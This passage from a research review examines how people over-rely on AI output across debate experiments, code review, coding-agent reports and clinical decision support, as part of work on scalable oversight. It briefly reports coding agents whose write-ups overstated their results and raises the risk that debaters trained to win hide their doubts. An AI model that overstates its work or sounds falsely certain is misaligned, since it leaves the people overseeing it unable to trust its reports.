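On the reliance measures defined earlier, the judges had a RAIR of 75% and an RSR of 49%. When they started out wrong and the consultant was right, they switched to the right answer three-quarters of the time, but they also gave up a right answer about half the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. In the 230 sessions with a wrong consultant, the false acceptance rate was 63%, although only 39% of the judges had started with the wrong answer. Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review study, who saw the AI's verdict without any arguments, gave up their right answers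 much less often (28%).

Consultancy also had a worse effect on judges' confidence. Among people with mainstream views who began and ended with the wrong answer, confidence rose by 20.0 points after consultancy and 9.9 after debate. Judges' Brier scores were better after debate (0.231) than after consultancy (0.335). Debate's advantage in accuracy was clearest for people with mainstream views. Skeptics improved in both formats, and the difference between the formats was small enough to be due to chance.

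### Human judges in 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, then either read a three-round debate or questioned a consultant who had been assigned a side, and chose again. Of the project's 507 human participants, the main comparison involved 92 in debate and 80 in consultancy.

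| Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Judges' confidence before | Judges' confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |

In debate, 19 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 switched from right to wrong. In consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. The debate judges started below chance, so guessing again at random would probably also have improved their accuracy, but it would have turned many right answers into wrong ones. The small number of switches from right to wrong is therefore good evidence that debate corrected mistakes. The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker, because the groups started 10 points apart and the 9-point gap in their final accuracy could be chance with so few people.

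Judges' confidence rose by 16 points in consultancy, where accuracy didn't improve, and by about 10 in debate, where it did. An overseer who went by the judges' confidence would therefore have preferred the worse format. Within the debate format, though, more confident judges were right more often. When Carro and colleagues pooled everyone who had read a debate on the question they were judging, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident. Some participants then discussed the question with other judges, and their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 while their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

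AI judges gave less consistent results in the same project. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. This is a reason not to assume that persuasive consultants would affect people to the same degree that they affected GPT-4-Turbo.

All three comparisons used assigned consultancy, in which a judge who always defers to the consultant is right only 50% of the time. A developer with an AI that is right 90% of the time would want to know whether judges who hear a debate can do better than 90%. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public experiment in which human judges using any such method had outperformed open consultancy with a modern frontier model. The 2026 experiment doesn't fill this gap either.

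### Whether a debater's style affects the verdict

None of these experiments varied how assertive a debater sounded while keeping its arguments fixed. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) came closest in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated debates about four detective stories, in which one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, to include professional-sounding jargon or logical fallacies, or to exploit anchoring, the judge's tendency to give extra weight to information seen early. They left the other side's text unchanged. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a culprit.

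The first speaker won 67% of the time when its own arguments had been rewritten and 50% when its opponent's had. Liu and colleagues estimate the average advantage from a rewrite as half this difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The advantage didn't depend on being right, because the researchers rewrote the arguments for the guilty and innocent suspects equally often. Presentation therefore affected the verdict even when an opponent was present.

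Jargon is the closest of the four styles to assertiveness, since it can make a speaker sound authoritative without adding evidence. Its estimated advantage was 7.2 points, but the interval ran from −3.9 to 17.8, so it may have had no effect. None of the styles had a statistically significant effect alone. The combined result reflects more than tone, because the longer arguments also contained an additional supporting reason and the fallacies changed the reasoning. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other, so a typical change of style might matter less.

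People who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a rhetorical trick might protect a judge. Because the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, the gap might also arise because people are more willing to call a side biased once they have rejected it.

Overall, the experiments favor debate over assigned consultancy for human judges, but they can't show that adding a second confident AI is the reason. An opponent also gives the judge evidence that the first AI left out, objections to its reasoning and a clear sign that the answer is in dispute. In the COVID-19 experiment, two AI raters both detected appeals to conflicting evidence in 67% of debates and in 43% to 56% of consultancies, depending on the consultant's side and the judge's views. That extra evidence might have helped just as much if both debaters had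 hedged.

A direct test would need four versions of the same debate: both sides assertive, both hedged, only the right side assertive, and only the wrong side assertive. If equal tones cancel out, judges should be about equally accurate in the first two versions. If unequal tones still influence them, they should do worst when only the wrong side is assertive. Presenting the same arguments as consultancies would show how much of the protection comes from having an opponent.

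The version in which only the wrong side is assertive deserves the most attention, because a truthful debater sometimes has doubts to report. If developers reward debaters for winning and judges prefer the side that sounds more certain, training could teach truthful debaters to hide those doubts, much as a biased reward model can discourage hedging in RLHF. Khan and colleagues found that selecting for persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, which is somewhat reassuring. But they measured persuasiveness by win rate, which doesn't show whether debaters won by sounding more certain or by finding better evidence.

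## Code review and reports written by coding agents

Unlike a debate judge, a code reviewer can run the program and get a result that doesn't depend on how confident anyone sounded. But reviewers can rarely test every case, and code has its own signals of confidence.

Developers usually submit code for review as a pull request, a set of proposed changes with a title and a description. Tidy code makes a good impression because a person who chose clear names and a consistent layout has often thought about the problem too, but a language model can write tidy code that is wrong. Passing tests are stronger evidence, but less so if the AI also wrote the tests. If it misunderstood when a discount applies, it can write code that calculates the wrong total and a test that expects that total, so the test will pass. A description that states flatly that the change fixes the problem can also make the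 code seem correct.

An AI reviewer's comments are also confidence cues. "There is a critical bug" shows a person where to look, while "The logic is sound" suggests that they can move on. Lines without comments may look as if the AI has checked them. A coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself, usually ends with a report on its work, and a busy person may read little beyond "the task is done."

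Researchers have hardly tested these cues. Only one of the code studies below, with 30 programmers, varied a signal of the AI's confidence. The other experiments varied whether people had AI help, how complex the code was or who had supposedly written it. The rest of the evidence comes from company records and surveys of what developers say they do.

The studies also cover two review tasks. A person reviewing AI-written code can wrongly approve it. A person reviewing code alongside an AI's comments can accept a wrong comment (a commission error) or miss a bug that the AI didn't mention (an omission error).

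### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

Wen and colleagues found that wrong programs can become more convincing to student reviewers even when training doesn't reward confident wording. Complexity may also make wrong code harder to reject. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) studied code revisions, small changes that someone proposes in response to a reviewer's comment and that others can accept with a single action. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study: 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labeled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

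Complex code is harder for reviewers to judge for themselves, so they might rely more on a confident description. The experiment doesn't show this, because people may have just overlooked more bugs in complex code. Earlier results on labeling code as machine-written are mixed. Rahman, Alam and colleagues cite a study of 37 students who accepted slightly fewer pull requests when a machine had supposedly written them, and another in which 28 students put more effort into some kinds of checking when they knew a language model had written the code.

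Developers say they are wary of AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Main reason to approve: tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
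| Main reason to approve: own reasoning through critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Main reason to approve: the explanation | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| Would block a change if part of it remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve it and document the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

These reviewers say they discount the cues that could mislead them. The drop in reliance on explanations could be due to chance, but the drops in initial trust and in reliance on tests are too large for that. They also said they would run or inspect tests more often for AI-written code (65.0% against 52.1%), so they seem to treat a passing test as necessary but no longer sufficient. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." Among the 158 people who explained why AI-written code was harder to approve, 29% mentioned code that looks right but is wrong, and 16% mentioned weak or misleading tests and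 explanations. The most common complaint, at 41%, was that the AI lacked knowledge of the project.

Respondents may not review code the way they say they do. Fewer said they would trace non-trivial logic in their heads for AI-written code (46.2%) than for human-written code (56.4%), which seems inconsistent with the greater weight they said they gave to their own reasoning. Answering the same questions about both kinds of code may also have encouraged them to report a difference. Respondents didn't judge any code, so the survey can't show whether wary reviewers catch more bugs.

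*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier decision, whether a pull request deserves a reviewer's time. Like the other paper, it reports on 239 practitioners from 31 countries, apparently from the same survey, so the two don't independently confirm each other. Respondents looked for a limited scope, a rationale that fits the project, checks beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code after approval. They did not reject AI-written pull requests outright. Because an AI can write a polished description in seconds, the description is little evidence that a person understands the change and will maintain it.

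*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of real projects by Duma and colleagues, which found that many AI-generated pull requests received no review and that people who did take part often steered the agent instead of independently reviewing its code. Another study it cites found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The reviewers may have examined the AI-generated code more closely, or the code may have been worse.

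### Reviewing code with an AI's comments in view

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how an AI's review affects experienced developers. They planted a total of 48 issues across Java and Python versions of six small programs. The issues included wrong logic, duplicated code and comments that didn't match the code. Twenty-nine developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, completed 72 reviews.

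A third of the reviews were entirely manual. For another third, the developers started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) and could keep, edit or delete its comments. For the rest, the researchers wrote a review that identified every planted issue, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers it was automatic.

| Measure | Manual | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
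| Planted issues found (typical review) | 50% | 50% | All |
| Time in minutes (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Reviewer's own confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised and reported more issues overall, but they found no more of the planted issues. Two outside developers rated the planted issues as more serious (2.2 on a three-point scale) than the other issues that ChatGPT raised (1.6). ChatGPT therefore added mostly minor issues. The developers also didn't save time, and the differences in time and in their confidence were small enough to be due to chance.

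The AI's comments changed where developers looked. Developers who started from an AI review tended to comment on the same lines as one another, although individual reviews covered about as many lines in each condition. Across all the manual reviews, developers commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 across those that started from ChatGPT's review.

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers added few of their own. Suppose a developer who finds 50% alone had searched just as thoroughly and then added ChatGPT's findings. If the two missed issues independently, together they would have found:

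1 − (0.58 × 0.50) = 0.71

That is 71%, compared with the 50% that developers typically found. The achievable figure was probably lower, because an issue that is hard for a person may also be hard for an AI. Still, the developers seem to have partly replaced their own search with ChatGPT's. On average, this isn't over-reliance by the definition used earlier, because they missed no more planted issues than developers working alone, but they lost the benefit a second reviewer could have brought.

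Tufano and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's review had almost exactly zero effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to about double, so a large effect in either direction is still possible. "Serious" is also relative here, since most of the planted issues affected how easy the code would be to maintain, not whether it worked.

The experiment didn't vary how confident the comments sounded, so developers might have kept just as many if ChatGPT had written "this may be a problem". They kept almost every comment in the complete reviews, which was sensible because those comments were all correct. Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers inspect the code themselves before consulting an automated review.

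Developers may not like that order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial of two tools at the Swedish company WirelessCar, one that presented an AI review at the start and one that answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred to start with the AI review, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show which tool helped them find more bugs.

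Company records also show that developers act on many AI comments. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied a GPT-4 review bot at Beko, a maker of home appliances. Developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved, meaning they had made the suggested change. Average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, though the trend varied between projects. Developers complained of faulty reviews and unnecessary corrections, and they may have followed other bad suggestions without noticing, so the 73.8% measures how often they accepted comments, not how often the comments were right.

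AI reviewers have improved much since these studies. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested them on 1,000 open-source pull requests, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. An agent using Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its five most important comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Performance dropped by as much as 25.5% on private company code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project.

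It is more reasonable to follow a better AI reviewer's comments, but the risk of omission errors remains. The best agent still missed more than a quarter of the known bugs, often in large changes or where the problem depended on code elsewhere. People are unlikely to find those bugs if they look mainly where the AI has commented. The score also counts only whether the known bug appeared among the comments, so it doesn't show how often a confident comment was wrong.

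### Checking published research with ChatGPT

A larger experiment found a similar problem in the code behind published research. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a social science article, look for errors in its code and data, and propose further checks of its conclusions.

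Human-only teams used no AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams were not supposed to read the article, code or data, and had to pass everything through ChatGPT. Errors counted as major if they could affect the claims being tested, such as a mistake in a key variable.

| Measure | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
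| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). They found slightly more minor errors, but that difference could easily be due to chance. AI help produced no gain on serious problems in the code-review experiment either.

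Deference may be one reason AI-assisted teams found fewer errors than human-only teams. A team that asks ChatGPT to look for errors and receives a tidy list may stop searching. But Brodeur and colleagues report that AI-assisted teams that sent more prompts found more errors than those that sent fewer. This doesn't fit the idea that more reliance simply causes more misses, although the difference could also be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people with strong coding skills may have tried harder in human-only teams, and that others may have shifted some responsibility to the AI. The human-only advantage was also uneven, since human-only teams working in the statistics program Stata found more major errors than all the other groups.

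In later focus groups, participants complained about ChatGPT's overconfidence, but they already knew the main results, which could have affected their memories. AI-assisted participants also said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the experiment found no significant difference in speed between their teams and the human-only ones. The teams used models from 2024, so the size of the loss may not be the same with current systems.

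### Reports from coding agents

The AI-led teams were in a similar position to a manager who reads only an agent's report. They did badly mostly because ChatGPT's work was poor, so their results don't show how readily people believe a confident report.

Coding agents' reports can be misleading. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The models achieved 15% and 2% of the human method's gain, and their write-ups overstated these results. A reader who saw only the write-up would have to repeat some of the experiments to discover this, which can take far more work than reading a few more lines of code.

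Having another AI review the report may not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues found cases in which AI reviewers relied on misleading descriptions or comments in the code. Their best agent ran code in only 9.7% of its turns and spent most of the rest reading and searching, so it too depended heavily on what it read.

Researchers could test how a confident report affects people by adapting the design of *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026). Reviewers in that experiment chose between two AI-written fixes for a security flaw, were told who had supposedly written them, and chose again. The code stayed the same, so the study's researchers attribute the changed choices to the stated authorship. A test of confidence could also keep the code the same and vary only whether the report says "This fixes the flaw" or "This probably fixes the flaw".

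### Showing developers where the model is unsure

Code doesn't show which of its parts are uncertain, but a programming tool can mark those most likely to be wrong. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos and Bansal, 2023) compared three versions of a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. The first showed plain suggestions. The second highlighted the tokens to which the language model had given the lowest probability. The third highlighted the tokens that, according to a separate prediction, the programmer would most likely need to edit.

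A model may give a variable name a low probability because a dozen other names would do equally well, and give a wrong formula a high probability because it is common in other programs. Highlights based on probability would then mark the harmless name but not the formula. Highlights based on predictions of what programmers will edit are closer to what a reviewer needs, though programmers also edit code for reasons of taste and miss some bugs.

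The 30 participants preferred highlights that were precise, informative, easy to interpret and not overwhelming. But the participants were writing code with a tool's help, so the study doesn't establish whether such highlights help a reviewer catch more bugs in a finished pull request. Yang and colleagues still list this as future work, and suggest training review agents to estimate their uncertainty accurately and direct people to the parts where it is highest.

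Such a display could backfire, as AI review comments seem to. If people concentrate on the highlighted lines, they may check the other lines less carefully and miss bugs in code that the model was confident about. An experiment should therefore count the bugs people find in highlighted and unhighlighted code separately, because a gain in one could hide a loss in the other.

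## Clinicians given wrong AI advice

Medical researchers have run dozens of experiments on AI advice but, like researchers who study code review, have rarely varied how confident the AI seems. They more often compare right advice with wrong advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI. Thirteen reported results separately for right and wrong advice, and only two tested the effect of showing clinicians how certain the AI was.

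Comparing how clinicians respond to right and wrong AI advice measures how much they follow wrong advice about work they are qualified to do. This matters because a confident tone would make little difference if they nearly always rejected wrong advice. The comparison can't isolate the effect of that tone, however.

### Wrong suggestions on medical images

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. The researchers had in fact written its suggestions. The first ten were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiology news site AuntMinnie, in *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, gives the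 share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Radiologists at all three experience levels did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

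These differences don't measure over-reliance directly, because the two columns cover different mammograms and right suggestions probably helped. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms in each column correctly without AI, then right suggestions would have raised that figure by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones would have lowered it by about 40.

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) shows how much a baseline without AI can matter. In cases where the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its diagnosis were right 27% of the time, and physicians without AI were right 24% of the time. The wrong advice did not visibly lower accuracy, because those cases were hard anyway. Without this baseline, the physicians who saw the AI's diagnosis would seem to rely on it far too much, since they were right in 64% of cases when the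 AI was right. The estimates for the cases the AI got wrong are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals about 29 points wide, so wrong advice could still have done some harm.

A fairer test shows people the same images with and without the AI's error. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on 20 scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI marked a harmless feature, such as a natural widening where one artery leaves another. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the AI's false marks. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The difficulty of the scans can't explain the change, but with 30 readings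 per group, one or two suggestible readers could account for much of it.

Written advice can have a similar effect. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents assessed breast images alongside a risk estimate from ChatGPT. The researchers prepared both correct and deliberately wrong estimates. For a benign case, the wrong estimate gave an intermediate risk of cancer instead of a low one. Residents chose the correct next step for the patient in 84.0% of assessments with a correct estimate and 67.3% with a wrong one. Their BI-RADS grades were also less accurate with wrong estimates (62.0% against 72.7%), though that difference could be due to chance. Wrong estimates mainly hurt the performance of residents early in their training.

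### Physicians trained to evaluate AI output

Training in AI's weaknesses might protect clinicians who lack long experience. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

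The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual references and, if they wished, ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

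The physicians' average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with advice containing the inserted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with errors.

These averages understate the effect of each error, because only three of the second group's six cases had errors. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the second group would have averaged about 62% on the other three, 23 points lower than with error-free advice.

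Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so some of the difference may reflect help from correct advice rather than harm from wrong advice. An earlier trial that Sánchez reviews suggests this help could be small. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But the physicians in Pakistan received ready-made recommendations, which may be easier to use than a chatbot they have to prompt.

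The trial also had no untrained group. It shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after a 20-hour course, but they might have done even worse without the training.

### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

The 223 dermatologists in the experiment by Küper and colleagues seem to have had the opposite problem. They rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider that ran from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". They then saw the AI's rating on a similar slider and could change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was right 80% of the time, and had it give wrong ratings for 5 of the 24 images.

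The participants usually kept their first answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10.0% of the time (RAIR) and kept their wrong answer in 1,245 cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85.6% of the time (RSR) and switched in only 82 cases. Their accuracy rose by just one percentage point, to about 65%, whereas following the AI every time would have given them 79%.

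In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) found that the 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians in a pilot study accepted AI advice much more readily. Each participant read 21 short primary care-style cases with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model, and 11 of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 84% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, even though they learned after every case whether the AI had been right and won or lost points accordingly.

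Participants did trust the wrong recommendations less, by an average of 0.77 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors. This can be consistent with accepting half of them, because trust can fall by degrees but participants could only accept or reject. Someone whose trust fell from 6 to 5 might still accept. When participants met their first wrong recommendation, average trust was about 3.5, a little below the middle of the scale, and 28 of the 68 accepted it. Choudhury and colleagues point out that the averages don't show that anyone recognized an error and accepted it anyway.

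### Why the results differ

Some of the contrast between the dermatologists and the nurses comes from how the researchers measured reliance. RSR leaves out the many cases where the dermatologists were wrong before they saw advice. Counting all their answers makes the two groups look more alike.

In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists looked for early cancer and precancerous changes in videos of the esophagus, with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. The table compares these groups and the physicians in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, using percentages calculated from the published figures.

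| Group | AI wrong: clinician wrong without AI | AI wrong: clinician wrong with AI | AI right: clinician right without AI | AI right: clinician right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 49% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Endoscopists | 55% | 64% | 73% | 81% |
| Physicians reading X-rays and scans | 76% | 73% | 45% | 64% |
| Nurses and physicians, written cases | not measured | 50% | not measured | 84% |

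When the AI's advice was wrong, the dermatologists' final answers were wrong in 56% of cases, compared with 50% for the nurses and physicians in the pilot. The dermatologists had already been wrong in 49% of these cases before they saw the advice, so the AI added only about 7 percentage points. The pilot's participants never judged the cases without AI, so nobody knows how much of their 50% was over-reliance. The comparison is also rough because Küper and colleagues counted any rating near the middle of the slider as wrong. Some of the dermatologists' "wrong" answers therefore expressed doubt rather than agreement with the AI.

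The dermatologists still shifted their ratings very little towards correct advice, and the design of the task may be one reason. They gave a rating before seeing the AI's and could keep it by doing nothing. The nurses saw a complete diagnosis and had to accept or reject it, but were not asked for an alternative. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the dermatologists' familiarity with skin images may also have mattered.

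Expertise seems to help people resist wrong advice. It did in the mammogram and aneurysm experiments, and *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example. When the study's software wrongly suggested or ruled out autism, trainees never reached the right diagnosis, while fully trained clinicians did 67% of the time. But the percentages imply that only about ten decisions involved wrong advice, about four of them by trainees.

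Experts may also resist correct advice. Jackson and colleagues reviewed ten studies of expertise and reliance. Five found that experts followed the AI less often, and five found no clear relationship. Roser and colleagues found that experts were less likely than other endoscopists to correct their own mistakes when the AI was right. An expert who ignores the AI will make fewer errors from relying on it too much, without being any better at spotting its mistakes.

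The evidence is mixed on whether people are more likely to follow advice that they can't easily check. The nurse pilot offers some support, since the gap in trust between right and wrong recommendations was smaller on cases that participants found hard, but this came from an exploratory analysis of a small sample. The dermatologists rarely deferred to the AI, even though they were right only about 64% of the time unaided and had only the image to check its advice against. Their confidence in their own judgment may have mattered more than their ability to test the AI's. None of these experiments varied the task, expertise and difficulty of checking separately, so they can't show which matters most.

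### Clinical tests of displayed confidence

Few clinical experiments have varied how certain the AI appears. Jackson and colleagues searched for studies published up to May 2025 with at least 30 participants. They found two that showed clinicians the AI's certainty and two that varied its style of advice.

One of them, *SPICED-ACS* (Knoery, Bond and colleagues, 2019), added a certainty index to a computer's interpretation of electrocardiograms. The task was to recognize STEMI, a type of heart attack that needs quick treatment. According to Jackson and colleagues, the index improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when it showed high certainty. The reviewers suggest that automation bias may be the reason. This would require the computer to have been confidently wrong about some electrocardiograms, because following a confident, correct diagnosis would have improved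 performance. If so, this is the closest clinical parallel to the effect of misleading confidence labels on puzzle solvers.

In the other experiment, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each reviewed eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, and each piece of advice came with a random confidence figure from 65% to 94%. The AI explained its advice either by drawing boxes on the X-ray or by showing a typical example of the same disease. When the advice was wrong, physicians were right only 24% to 26% of the time, depending on the type of explanation, compared with 85% to 93% when the advice was right.

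The confidence figure had no measurable effect on how sure physicians were of their diagnosis or how useful they found the advice. When the advice was right, though, physicians from other specialties did better with boxes than with examples only if the AI showed high confidence, while radiologists did so only if it showed low confidence. This comparison can't show whether higher confidence made anyone accept more wrong advice. The researchers also drew more precise boxes for high-confidence advice, so the confidence figure wasn't the only difference.

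The dermatologists also saw percentages. These were always between 75% and 85% on the slider when the AI advised that a lesion was malignant, and between 15% and 25% when it advised that the lesion was benign. The AI therefore appeared fairly confident on every image, whether its advice was right or wrong.

The endoscopists saw a less obvious confidence cue, the AI's colored mark, which stayed on the screen for some lesions and flickered for others. The mark had been steady in 82.2% of cases where endoscopists changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one, but in only 37.5% of cases where they changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one. Steadiness may therefore have been a useful clue to whether the AI was right. But these percentages cover only changed diagnoses, so they don't show whether endoscopists followed steady marks more often than flickering ones. A lesion that makes the mark flicker may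 also be harder for a person to see. Roser and colleagues didn't test displayed probabilities but suggest doing so in future research.

The evidence on wording is no stronger. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, people agreed with the AI more when it told them what to do than when it gave them neutral information. An instruction sounds more certain, but it also recommends an action, and that could explain the result instead of the tone. The other study found that assertive advice improved some of clinicians' attitudes to an AI for breast imaging, but this doesn't show that they followed wrong advice more often.

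A broader review gives indirect support for an effect of perceived certainty. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians and other health workers using AI, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these 53, 38 reported that such features made the AI easier to interpret or diagnoses more accurate. But 22 found that some styles of explanation increased mental effort, or led to over-reliance when people inferred more certainty than the AI's output warranted. Some studies found both, so the same display can help in one respect and harm in another.

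Despite this thin evidence, displaying the AI's confidence is a popular proposal for making clinicians more careful. According to Medical Xpress (2023), Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output as one way to reduce automation bias. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said the AI's confidence level was among the features they most wanted, though one was interested in it "only a little". But the electrocardiogram study gives some reason to worry that displaying a probability would make the AI's most confident mistakes look safer.

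### What applies to raters

Careful instructions or a short course would probably not be enough to protect raters from wrong AI advice. In the clinical experiments, even physicians with years of training and a course in evaluating AI output did worse when the advice contained errors. Most raters check facts outside their specialty, if they have one, so they are more like the inexperienced radiologists than the very experienced ones. They also have less reason than a dermatologist to prefer their own first impression.

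It is harder to predict how large the effect would be for raters. The AI was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms and 52% of the nurses' cases, and a rater's AI assistant may make far fewer mistakes. Rare errors could be harder to catch, because long runs of right answers give people reason to stop checking, as the first ten mammograms were meant to do. Frequent errors might make people warier.

The clinical results may not predict what clinicians do at work. Only 2 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. No patient suffers from a mistake in a simulation, so the participants' position is more like a rater's than a doctor's. A clinician in a hospital may be able to order another test or ask a colleague before acting, but a rater with three minutes usually can't, and a wrong label may go into the training data without anyone looking at it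 again.

The label "AI" may matter less than the advice itself. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) found in *Do as AI say* that physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to reject wrong advice, whether it was attributed to an AI or a person. This suggests that warning raters about machines would address only part of the problem, since a wrong diagnosis from any source can draw their attention to the findings that fit it.

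The clinical evidence gives little guidance on whether to show raters a confidence score, but more reason to be careful about showing them a verdict. The radiologists were misled by suggested BI-RADS categories, not percentages. An assistant that labels a sentence "accurate" gives a rater the same kind of advice, even if it hides its confidence score.

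## Withholding the AI's confidence and verdict from raters

A developer could show raters only the evidence the AI found and hide its verdict and confidence score. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in a fact-checking study, where they also used the AI's confidence to decide which sentences needed human review. Raters did best when they saw only the evidence. This is a good reason to be careful about showing raters the AI's verdict and reasoning, but the results don't show that displaying its confidence was harmful.

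### How the assistant works

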